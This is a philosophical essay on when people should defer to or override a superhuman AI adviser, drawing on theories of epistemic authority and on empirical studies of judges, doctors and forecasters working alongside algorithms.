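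In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz considered how large an exception authority could tolerate, and distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, all of them whole except one, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. Another total might be wrong by thousands, and nobody would know without redoing the sum. Raz left open whether clear mistakes are binding, but argued that authority could still do its job if they were not, because people can notice them without repeating the authority's reasoning. An exception for all great mistakes would be different, because people would have to check every decision to find out whether it bound them.

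A report of a leak in a pipe that the company removed last year would be a clear mistake. The colleague's phone call is more like the important new evidence that, for Raz, could release the neighbours from the arbitrator's ruling, because nothing about the system's answer looks wrong in itself. Raz's two exceptions together cover most of the cases in which Nadia would do well to override the system. But they work only if what looks like a clear mistake to her usually is one, and that becomes less certain the more the adviser's judgment surpasses hers.

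### Advice that sounds absurd

Lackey's main objection to pre-emption concerns advice that seems obviously wrong. Zagzebski discussed a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Lackey argued that if the doctor's opinion has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient has no reasons left for rejecting it. Zagzebski replied that the patient can stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey challenges Zagzebski to explain what would entitle the patient to do so.

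Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version of pre-emption based on a familiar kind of evidence called an undercutting defeater. Suppose a factory worker sees some widgets that look red, and then a colleague tells him that they are under a red lamp. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are. Constantin and Grundmann think that an expert's opinion affects a layperson's evidence in the same way. It gives her good reason to believe that somebody better qualified has already evaluated that evidence, so she should stop relying on it directly. This also partly answers McMyler, because the lamp is an everyday reason not to believe something on the basis of what would otherwise be good evidence.

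Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, develops the argument through the example of a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that any two events are either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience seems to contradict him, but Einstein had everyday experience too and almost certainly took it into account. If Sara adds her experience to his conclusion, she counts that kind of evidence twice and moves away from the judgment she herself regards as better. Grundmann limits the argument to cases in which the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that equally rational people could draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

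The argument does not yet apply to Nadia, because the system has no audio from the pipe. Suppose the company now gives it her recordings, and it is still right 95 per cent of the time after making the best possible use of them. Her verdict then adds nothing to the system's. The system will be right in 95 per cent of the cases where they disagree, just as it is in the rest, and if she lowered her confidence in its verdict to 89 per cent because she disagreed, she would be counting the recordings twice. Whether pre-emption is correct for her therefore depends on what information the system has already used, as Raz's dependence thesis would suggest.

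Grundmann thinks that Zagzebski's reply about the pills fails if the patient relies on her own medical beliefs. The doctor's opinion has already undercut those beliefs, so they cannot count against it, just as a very vivid red could not show that the lamp was off. She can still use reasons from outside medicine. For example, she needs no medical training to see that she could not keep taking four thousand pills an hour, which is more than one a second, while she sleeps.

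Grundmann accepts that laypeople will have to believe some things that sound absurd, and he does not think this a serious drawback. If a rope fits tightly round the equator and someone adds 12 metres to it, it can stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people would guess that the gap would be close to nothing. If Lackey's patient had evidence that favoured "the doctor is wrong" by a thousand to one, she should reject the advice of a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time. But the rope example shows that a feeling of certainty is not always evidence of that strength.

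### Rules for deferring to AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines. Lange argues that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are reliable and better placed than their users to answer correctly, whether or not they have beliefs. Under what he calls *AI preemptionism*, a user should let such a system's output replace her own reasons for or against a claim. He grants that the track-record argument makes this view attractive, especially as some systems are free of fatigue and human biases in narrow fields, but he thinks three objections to Zagzebski's view are even more serious when the authority is an AI.

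One objection to pre-emption is that an expert may overlook something a layperson knows. Users who are impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already considered whatever they have in mind, and never mention it. Lackey objects that pre-emption can trap people in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Lange adds that algorithms can shape what people read without their noticing, and that AI systems do not show the hesitation or incoherence that can expose a bad human expert. The second point is less true of systems that report how uncertain they are. The remaining objection is that people must give up their own grounds for a belief under pre-emption and may get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis from a machine does not understand it. Christoph Jäger had raised a related worry in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and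 Understanding* (2015), where he called Zagzebski's view a "Hobbesian approach".

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which a system's output contributes to a user's reasons without replacing them. He turns it into a rule. The user should defer to the system by default, but should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
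- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

In practice this is close to what defenders of pre-emption recommend. Outside the four situations the user defers, and the exception for new evidence matches one of the limits Grundmann places on his own argument. The rule also needs qualifying. The exception for recurring errors makes sense only when the errors are concentrated in kinds of case that users can recognise. Nadia's system errs repeatedly, in 50 of every thousand alarms, yet she does best to follow it. New evidence should make her reconsider, but it should change her answer only if it is stronger than 19 to 1. If the adviser is superhuman, no human expert is comparably reliable, so only another AI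 system could trigger the exception for conflicting authorities.

Lange suggests that a user with new evidence can either weigh it herself or give it to the system and ask again. Asking again is often better. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds. You should not accept her 5 per cent, but if she knows more than you about cloud seeding, you should believe what she would believe if you told her, rather than guess its effect yourself. Asking a human expert again may require another appointment, while Nadia can type what her colleague said into the system.

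Lange claims three advantages for his view. First, it explains why it can be reasonable to distrust a system that has not shown itself to be reliable. Second, it gives a reason based on accuracy, as well as morality, for keeping people in control, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. That reason will weaken if AI systems become better than people at noticing exceptions. Third, he expects his view to slow the loss of human expertise, because users have to stay alert. Raz's version of pre-emption may do this equally well, because it allows Nadia to judge every alarm herself for practice, provided that she doesn't act on her judgment.

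Proponents of another compromise, *epistemic heed*, are more concerned with what people lose by not exercising their judgment. They draw on Aristotle's idea that practical wisdom is part of a flourishing life and that people acquire it through practice. Bostrom advised deferring to a superintelligence whenever feasible. Under epistemic heed, people should use their own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to what the superintelligence recommends. They would first reach their own conclusion, then try to understand the system's conclusion and reasoning, compare the two, and tend to follow the system where it is evidently superior. Proponents answer the complaint that this wastes effort by pointing out that people sometimes walk when driving would be quicker, because walking is good for them.

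The principle offers little guidance on what to do when a person has gone through all these steps and still disagrees. If she follows the system anyway, she acts as she would have by deferring, though she may have learned something. If she often sticks to her own conclusion, she loses accuracy, as Nadia did when she overrode at random. It is also unclear how she could understand the reasoning of a system far more capable than she is. Epistemic heed is more convincing as advice on staying in practice than as a way of settling disagreements with a better judge.

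### Letting the expert decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) connect deference in belief with deference in action. On their definition, a person defers to an expert if, for any decision she might face, she would like it settled by the expert's probabilities at least as much as by her own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney.

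An older principle, Reflection, requires you to copy the expert. If her probability for rain is 80 per cent, yours should be too. Dorst and colleagues show that this fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. In one of their examples there are two possibilities, A and B, which you think equally likely. If A is true, the expert is 90 per cent confident of A. If B is true, she is 80 per cent confident of B, and so only 20 per cent confident of A. If you learn that she is 90 per cent confident of A, you can work out that A is certainly true, so copying her 90 per cent would be a mistake. Still, she is closer to the truth than you were in either case, and before hearing from her you would gladly have let her place any bet on your behalf.

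A popular amendment to Reflection allows for modest experts but is too permissive. It is possible to satisfy it while "deferring" to someone who always gives the wrong answer a probability of 80 per cent. Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between the two, Total Trust:

E<sub>you</sub>(X | E<sub>expert</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is any uncertain quantity, such as the profit from a decision, E is somebody's estimate of it, and t is any number. In words, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, your own estimate should be at least t. The main theorem is that anyone who satisfies Total Trust also satisfies Value, and vice versa.

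Part of the proof shows that if Total Trust fails, Value fails too. Suppose Total Trust fails for some gamble, so that you would value it at only £90 even after learning that the expert values it at £100 or more. If the choice were between the gamble and £99 in cash, the expert would take the gamble whenever she valued it at £100 or more, and in just those cases you would expect to end up £9 worse off than with the cash. You would therefore do better to take the cash yourself than to let her choose, so Value fails.

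Dorst and colleagues also prove that Value is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) extends this result to measures that score all of a person's estimates together. Both results support the idea behind the service conception that trusting someone's judgment and being willing to act on it go together. But Value is a very high standard, because the expert must be the better choice for every decision.

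Nadia's original system fails Total Trust, because when she has heard nothing and the system reports a 95 per cent chance of a leak, her own estimate should be 89 per cent. It follows that she would do better to make at least one decision herself, such as whether to dig up the busy road, which requires a 92 per cent chance. She should still let the system decide whenever she only needs to know which answer is more likely. An adviser's much better record is therefore not enough reason for a person to hand over every decision in its field.

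Value also compares letting the expert decide with deciding on the opinions one had before hearing from her, much as Raz's normal justification thesis does. It leaves out the option of hearing the advice first and combining it with what one already knows. *Local Trust*, a blog post on the same approach, describes a forecaster, Alice, who is clearly better than we are at predicting the weather. When she announces a 75 per cent chance of rain, our best estimate is 70 per cent. We would rather use her probabilities than the ones we started with, but we do better still by combining the two. Someone who cannot combine them correctly may be better off leaving the decision to Alice.

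## When overriding a better adviser is a mistake

Nadia, who checks alarms for the water company, should override the leak detector only when she has evidence strong enough to outweigh its record. That rule suits someone who weighs evidence correctly, but step 5 of the argument for obedience is the claim that people as they are would be irrational to override a superhuman adviser. Researchers have measured how well judges, doctors and forecasters do when they can depart from an algorithm's recommendations. Usually they would have done better to follow the algorithm, though some people improve on it. These results alone don't show that the rest were irrational rather than just wrong.

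### One override and a policy of overriding

A single override is irrational, whatever the outcome, if the person's own evidence when she decides indicates that following the advice would serve her aims better. Suppose Tom takes less warfarin than the system recommends because the recommended number strikes him as unlucky. His override is irrational even if a later test shows that the full dose would have been too much. But if he takes less because the laboratory has called to say it mixed up his sample, the override is rational, even if the laboratory turns out to be wrong.

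A policy of overriding is a rule or habit about when to depart from advice, such as doing so whenever one feels certain. Keeping a policy is irrational if one has good reason to think that another, such as never overriding, would do better over all the cases the policy covers. A bad policy can be hard to notice while one is following it. Suppose Nadia overrides the system on a hundred alarms because she feels certain it is wrong, and she is right about twenty of them. Each override seemed well founded when she made it. Once she knows this record, her certainty about the next alarm means about a 20 per cent chance that she is right, unless she can point to something that sets that alarm apart. Until she knows it, she is making mistakes without being irrational. Many people never find out their record, because nobody can tell them what would have happened if they had followed the advice.

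All this assumes that the person and the adviser have the same aim. Suppose a navigation app recommends the motorway because it is faster, and a driver takes the coast road. If she thinks the coast road is faster, she is mistaken. If she wants to look at the sea, she has made no mistake, because the app's recommendation was based only on speed. Her choice would then be irrational only if it kept her from something she wanted more, such as catching a ferry. So when aims differ, an override is irrational only if it serves the person's own aims badly.

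### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in a 1954 book. A formula predicts from facts about a man, such as his age and profession, that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. An observer knows that he has just broken his leg. She should ignore the formula, because it can't take the fracture into account and its good record comes from predictions about people who could walk. But the book is best known for its evidence that simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experienced clinicians.

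The case is easy because anyone can verify that the leg is broken, and a broken leg almost settles whether the man will go out. Most information that people have and formulas lack is much weaker evidence. If the observer had instead noticed that the man looked tired, she would still have had information the formula lacked, but not enough to overturn a prediction of 90 per cent. The danger is that she would give his tiredness as much weight as a broken leg.

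Private information is one of four good grounds for an override. The second is a visible malfunction, as when the system tells Tom, whose usual dose of warfarin is 4 milligrams, to take 400. The third is that the question lies outside the range the adviser was tested on, as when a doctor consults a system with an excellent record in adults about a newborn. This removes the doctor's reason for deferring, but it doesn't show that her own judgment is better, especially if she rarely treats newborns. The fourth is that the advice may not take one of the person's aims into account. For example, the woman with the failing heart valve may never have told the system about her daughter's wedding.

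Meehl's formula had no input for a broken leg, but someone using a modern AI system can mention the leg, or the wedding, and ask again before overriding its advice.

### Judges who override an algorithm

The most careful field evidence on overriding comes from bail courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to detain defendants before trial. By law, the judges had to release most people while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. For each defendant, they saw the recommendation of a simple algorithm that added up points for factors such as age and previous convictions. They could override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

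A judge may override because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged a defendant, or because she wants to release more people in general. Only the first is a disagreement about facts. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 85 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 85 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking of defendants, but was more lenient than its designers, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

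Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the judges who released nearly everyone to estimate how risky the whole group was.

They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure is less precise. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Of the people the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone, so the people kept in jail were probably less risky on average than those released.

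The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, and not just by luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, but they differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money troubles, while the unskilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more unrelated low-risk defendants.

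The skilled judges show that private information can justify overriding a better adviser, though the adviser here was only a points system, and a stronger one might leave them less to correct. But it is hard for a judge to know whether she is one of the skilled ones. Years of experience did not predict skill, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. A judge who knew only the overall result should put the chance that her overrides help at about one in ten. It would be irrational for her to go on overriding as before without evidence that she was an exception. Before the study, though, she had no way of learning what the people she detained would have done if released, so it would be harsh to call these judges irrational, even though most of them were making mistakes.

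Without a comparison of this kind, we can learn very little from how often people override an adviser. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The study has no independent record of who had a clot. Fewer than 4 per cent of patients had another scan within 30 days, and treatment can dissolve a clot in the meantime.

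### People, AI and both together

Laboratory experiments can compare the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In almost all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

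The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern, with the percentage of correct answers in each condition:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
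| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the better the adviser is compared with its user, the less the user can add by overriding it.

When an AI gives a complete answer that a person can accept or change, the person scores lower than the AI only if they change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Accepting every AI answer about the hotel reviews would have scored 73 per cent, but the participants scored 69. Trusting the AI too much could explain why they did no better than the AI, but not why they did worse.

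These experiments used systems that now look primitive, but the pattern is the same with generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Results also vary widely between experiments. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, which is a way of avoiding overrides.

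But in some experiments, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who had the final say over a language model's stock orders scored about 10 per cent higher than the model alone or people alone, whichever did better. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared people's answers to questions with and without help from GPT-4o and a weaker model. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve, so they cannot have just been copying its answers. Both models are now old, and a stronger one would fail on fewer questions.

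People's judgment can also be valuable even when they are poor at deciding when to rely on it. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study that pooled more than 40,000 human and AI diagnoses. Mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two make different kinds of mistake. Since the diagnoses were combined without anyone overriding anyone else, this result favours systematically combining human opinions, as the total-evidence view would recommend, over giving one person a veto.

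People may also get better at overriding if they can see how their overrides turn out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which reanalyzed the studies from the 2024 review, found tentative evidence of better results when participants learned whether their answers were right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people had this feedback and with losses when they did not. Explanations alone may give people more to disagree with. The bail judges were in an especially poor position to learn because they never saw what detained defendants would have done if released.

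### Doctors and forecasters

Some of the best recent trials are in medicine. The extended version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked. The scoring rewarded appropriate actions and penalised harmful ones and omissions, giving the most weight to serious errors.

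Doctors with access to AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors left out. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, their scores would have risen above those of the GPT-5.4 answers they received. The doctors had therefore thought of useful things that the AI had missed, and their mistake was to leave out what it suggested.

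Not all of these omissions were overrides. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average, and some may have skimmed its answer or forgotten part of it. The models were also unsafe to follow blindly. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, usually because the AI had left out something important. The AI's omissions are a reason for doctors to add to its advice rather than reject it.

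*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three earlier randomised trials that support the same conclusion. In these trials, two with GPT-4 and a third from 2026, doctors using AI did not automatically beat AI alone. The paper also describes an experiment showing that doctors can go wrong by failing to override AI. Researchers deliberately gave clinicians biased AI recommendations, which made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

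People are sometimes right to override AI advice. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors followed 50.5 per cent of the relevant guidelines unaided and 70 per cent after reading AI recommendations. One doctor rejected a recommendation to start a patient on levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, because a second test had not yet confirmed the diagnosis. The override was sound, and the doctor could justify it by pointing to the missing test.

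Forecasting offers a cleaner measure, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley to forecast questions from Polymarket, a betting market. Some worked without AI, and others had one of four language models. Ming later sorted the AI users by how they had used the model. The scores below measure error, so lower is better, and anyone who always answered "50 per cent" would score 25.

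| Forecasters | Number of people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who checked their guesses did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. The nine who reasoned with the AI beat the best of the models, which scored 4.6. They stood out for curiosity, intellectual humility and skill at seeing other points of view. Ming calls the study a pilot, and it cannot show that one way of using AI causes better forecasts, because it compares two groups of nine that were sorted after the fact. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) used prediction markets for a related task, forecasting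 whether scientific findings would hold up. People trading without AI did best in some fields, and markets mixing people and AI did best in another.

### Questions that people find easy

On the whole, these results support overriding rarely. One tempting version of this policy is to override only clear errors, which Raz thought people could disregard without undermining an authority. This exception matters because even very capable advisers make clear errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a group counted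 as correct only if a model got all four variants right four times each, the average for these five fell to 86 per cent. Nearly three quarters of all the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

People also make mistakes on easy questions, so it doesn't follow that they should trust their own eyes whenever a model gets one wrong. Individual human raters got 90.8 per cent right on the original question from each group, even though Kelly and colleagues had kept only original questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 per cent right on the whole set.

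The questions that gave people more trouble were not harder for the models, so we can treat their errors as roughly unrelated. If these figures apply to the same thousand questions, the model will be right and the person wrong about 90 times, and the reverse will happen about 20 times. When the two disagree about an easy question, the model is therefore more than four times as likely to be right. With Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2 per cent, the odds would be about even.

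However, the person can look again. Raters typically took about a minute per question, and many of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter. If she counts the mugs twice more and gets the same number each time, she has much better evidence than her first impression. An exception for clear errors makes sense if "clear" means that she has checked the answer directly, but much less sense if it means only that the answer looks wrong.

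She can also ask the model again, but this only sometimes helps. About half of the models' shortfall in consistency came from questions they answered correctly on only some tries, and the rest from questions they got wrong every time. She can't easily find a model's weak spots by trying similar questions either, because failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants. A model can make an elementary error well within the range where people have tested it.

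A rule that let people override only clear errors would still be too strict, because it would rule out overriding in cases like the broken leg. An adviser can also give flawless advice on how to achieve something the person doesn't want.

### Overrides that reflect different aims

Almost all of this evidence comes from narrow tasks with an agreed measure of success. The bail judges had one legal aim, and Angelova and colleagues note that their method would be hard to apply to sentencing or college admissions, where people may properly pursue several aims. In the treatment-plan study, specialists rated medical benefit and harm to the patient but not cost. A doctor who left out an expensive test of slight benefit would lose points, even though the patient might prefer not to pay for it. Some of what these studies count as error may therefore be disagreement about aims.

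Still, having different aims justifies fewer overrides than one might think. A judge who believes that the city jails too many people has a reason to release more of them, but no reason to ignore the algorithm's ranking when she chooses whom to release. Most judges could have released just as many people with less misconduct by following the ranking. Likewise, the woman with the failing heart valve can rely on her adviser's estimate of how much risk waiting for the wedding would add, even if she then decides to accept that risk against its recommendation.

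The adviser might go further and tell her that the wedding is not worth the risk. None of these studies tests that kind of advice, and it is hard to see how a study could score it. A new arrest shows that a judge was wrong to expect good behaviour, and a market eventually pays out. But if she has the operation and misses the wedding, her survival will not show that she chose well.

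## Whether people can know that the adviser is better

Step 3 of the argument for obedience is that people can know the adviser is better than they are. Tom can look up how often the warfarin system has been right, and Nadia's company can dig up a road to see whether the pipe leaks. The woman with the failing heart valve has much less evidence to judge by if her adviser tells her the wedding isn't worth the risk. On Raz's account, what she could find out affects whether the adviser has any authority over her, because an authority must be knowable to its subjects.

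His reason was that people can't make good use of an authority they can't identify. Suppose a driver in a strange city has ten navigation apps that all look alike. One picks the best route 95 per cent of the time and the other nine do so 40 per cent of the time, while she would manage 70 per cent by reading the signs. If she knew which app was the good one, she should follow it. If she had to pick an app at random, her chance of getting the best route would be only 45.5 per cent, so she should keep reading the signs. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) applies to AI systems a similar idea from the philosopher Edward Craig, that a good informant must be competent and must also show some sign of competence that the inquirer can detect.

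Kirby points out that people can conform to reason reliably without believing anything about legitimacy. If the driver's employer fined her for leaving the good app's route, she would take the best route nearly every time, whatever she thought of the app. Kirby concludes that Raz cared about more than results. On this reading, people use authority, on their own judgment, to act better, and they can hardly do so without some reason to think it works.

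### Subjects who disagree

This reading fits Raz's reply to Wolff, but Kirby finds that it conflicts with Raz's other work. Raz also defended governments that act on the truth about what is good, even when some citizens reject it. Suppose eating meat is seriously wrong and a government bans it for that reason. One citizen has studied the question for years and still believes animals have no rights. If an authority binds only people who reliably believe it is legitimate, the ban doesn't bind him. He keeps his self-reliance, but the government loses its authority over the people who disagree with it. If that belief isn't required, the ban binds him, but he isn't relying on his own judgment when he obeys. Raz seems to have wanted both results. He wrote that a person's own judgment directs her to recognise an authority, and also that Nazis and religious extremists are "the people we need a government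 to control".

Kirby rejects several solutions to this problem. One is that the citizen only needs to be able to reach the right belief through proper inquiry. Kirby replies that long inquiry into subjects like abortion and animal rights has often hardened disagreement, and that if inquiry did bring everyone to agree, a government could appeal to that agreement and wouldn't need Raz's theory. Another proposed solution is that a person of normal capacities could know. If "normal" means average, a government would lose authority whenever most people were mistaken. If it means able to see the truth, the condition rules out almost nothing, because it could be met even if no actual citizen had that ability.

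Raz also wrote that people can understand these things "in principle". Kirby supposes that Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true and that John Rawls investigates it at length but still rejects it. Rawls could have known the truth if he had started with different beliefs, but Kirby thinks this sense of "could" is too weak, because even his dog could know the truth if it were a libertarian philosopher. The last option is that the government has authority only over those who accept it and may coerce the rest without having authority over them. It could then stop the citizen from buying meat, but it couldn't punish him for breaking the law, because the law never bound him.

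That last option doesn't help an adviser that can't compel anyone. The appeal to inquiry works better for AI systems than for governments, at least on factual matters, because a man who distrusts the warfarin system would probably change his mind if he studied its record. But the dilemma remains when advice depends on contested values. It threatens both step 6 of the argument for obedience, which extends the adviser's authority to a whole people, including those who reject its values, and step 7, on which they all still rule themselves.

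Philosophers who write about authority over belief face the same choice. Under Christoph Jäger's definition, which Lange favours, an authority must be in a much better position than the person, and she must correctly believe that it can and will help her. A brilliant system is therefore not yet an authority for her if she has never heard of it or distrusts it.

### Acting as if the adviser had authority

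Placani doubts that Raz's main test can give anyone the belief that his knowability condition requires. She relies on a distinction that Raz also used, between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim is to believe that there is sufficient reason to act as if it were true. A scientist can accept a theory as a basis for research without believing it. Conversely, someone about to climb a very tall ladder may believe it is stable but not accept this until she has checked.

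The test in the normal justification thesis is whether a person would act better on her reasons if she treated someone else's directives as binding. Placani argues that if she would, she has reason to act as if the person giving them were a legitimate authority, but she hasn't yet learned that he is one.

A defender of Raz could reply that passing the test is what makes an authority legitimate. On his theory, something has authority over Tom roughly because he would do better by following it, on matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for himself. If the theory is correct and Tom knows that the warfarin system meets these conditions, he has nothing more to find out about its legitimacy. This reply works only if the conditions are sufficient, and by 2010 Raz had accepted that they sometimes aren't. Tom may not care, because he takes the same tablets whether he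 believes the system has authority or only acts as if it does. But anyone who wants to tell him that he has a duty to take them needs the stronger conclusion that the system does have authority.

Placani also doubts that people can always compare the value of being right with the value of deciding for themselves. To tell whether an authority helps them follow "right reason", people need some idea of what right reason favours, and Raz said little about that. People with different values and traditions would test the same authority differently and reach different verdicts. Placani also reports an objection that Raz asks people to keep checking how well an authority serves their reasons while excluding those same reasons from their decisions. Nadia can do both as long as the crew digs, because she may judge each alarm privately, follow the system anyway and then compare her judgement with the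 system's once the crew has dug.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two rival experts to trust without becoming an expert. Socrates raises a similar problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. This evidence is harder to use when one of the experts is a superhuman adviser.

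Novices usually can't judge an expert's arguments directly, because they can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But a novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point her rival makes and that the rival never rebuts hers. Goldman thought this could be a sign that the first expert knows more. He was warier of quick, smooth answers, which may only show practice at debating. Chatbots answer almost every question quickly and smoothly, even when they are wrong.

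Showing people the system's reasoning may make matters worse. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that the step-by-step reasoning many systems display makes them seem to know more than their users do, which encourages users to defer. People trust a clock or a calculator because of its design and calibration, not because it seems to know more than they do. The paper allows that an AI system can be a legitimate authority on a task if its users understand well enough what it can and cannot do. That is easier with a system that reorganises a user's notes than with one that advises on foreign policy.

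Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copy one another. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion. The same is true of Nadia's leak detector. A report from the system alone puts the odds of a leak at 19 to 1. If the company installs a second copy of the system and feeds it the same data, the copy will agree whether or not there is a leak, so the odds will stay at 19 to 1. If a different system of equal accuracy also reports a leak, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the odds rise to 361 to 1. If the second system instead confirms 95 per cent of the first one's correct reports but also half of its false alarms, their agreement gives odds of only about 36 to 1. Many AI systems learn from much the same text, so their agreement is probably stronger evidence than a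 copy's but weaker than an independent system's, and it is hard to know how strong.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman relied on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. It could fail, for example, if the followers chose their guru carefully. If forty hospitals tested several systems and all adopted the same one, their choice would be evidence in its favour, even though they would then all get their answers from it.

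Credentials raise a different difficulty, because examiners certify a trainee by testing her on things they already know, and they can't do this on questions where the adviser surpasses every human. Goldman suggested that once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can vouch for others. People could likewise verify one AI system and use it to examine a more capable one, but the examiner might miss faults that it didn't understand. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers human oversight more broadly, describing it as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. It concludes that the quality of this oversight will determine how far people can trust AI systems.

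Evidence of bias is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes that trusted AI advisers could help the world agree on how to avoid catastrophe, but he concedes that the companies making them would have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risks, that people may find it too hard to validate the advice, and that many groups will claim to have built truthful AI. A novice who finds that one human expert is biased can turn to another, but if the only superhuman adviser is biased, he has no equally good alternative.

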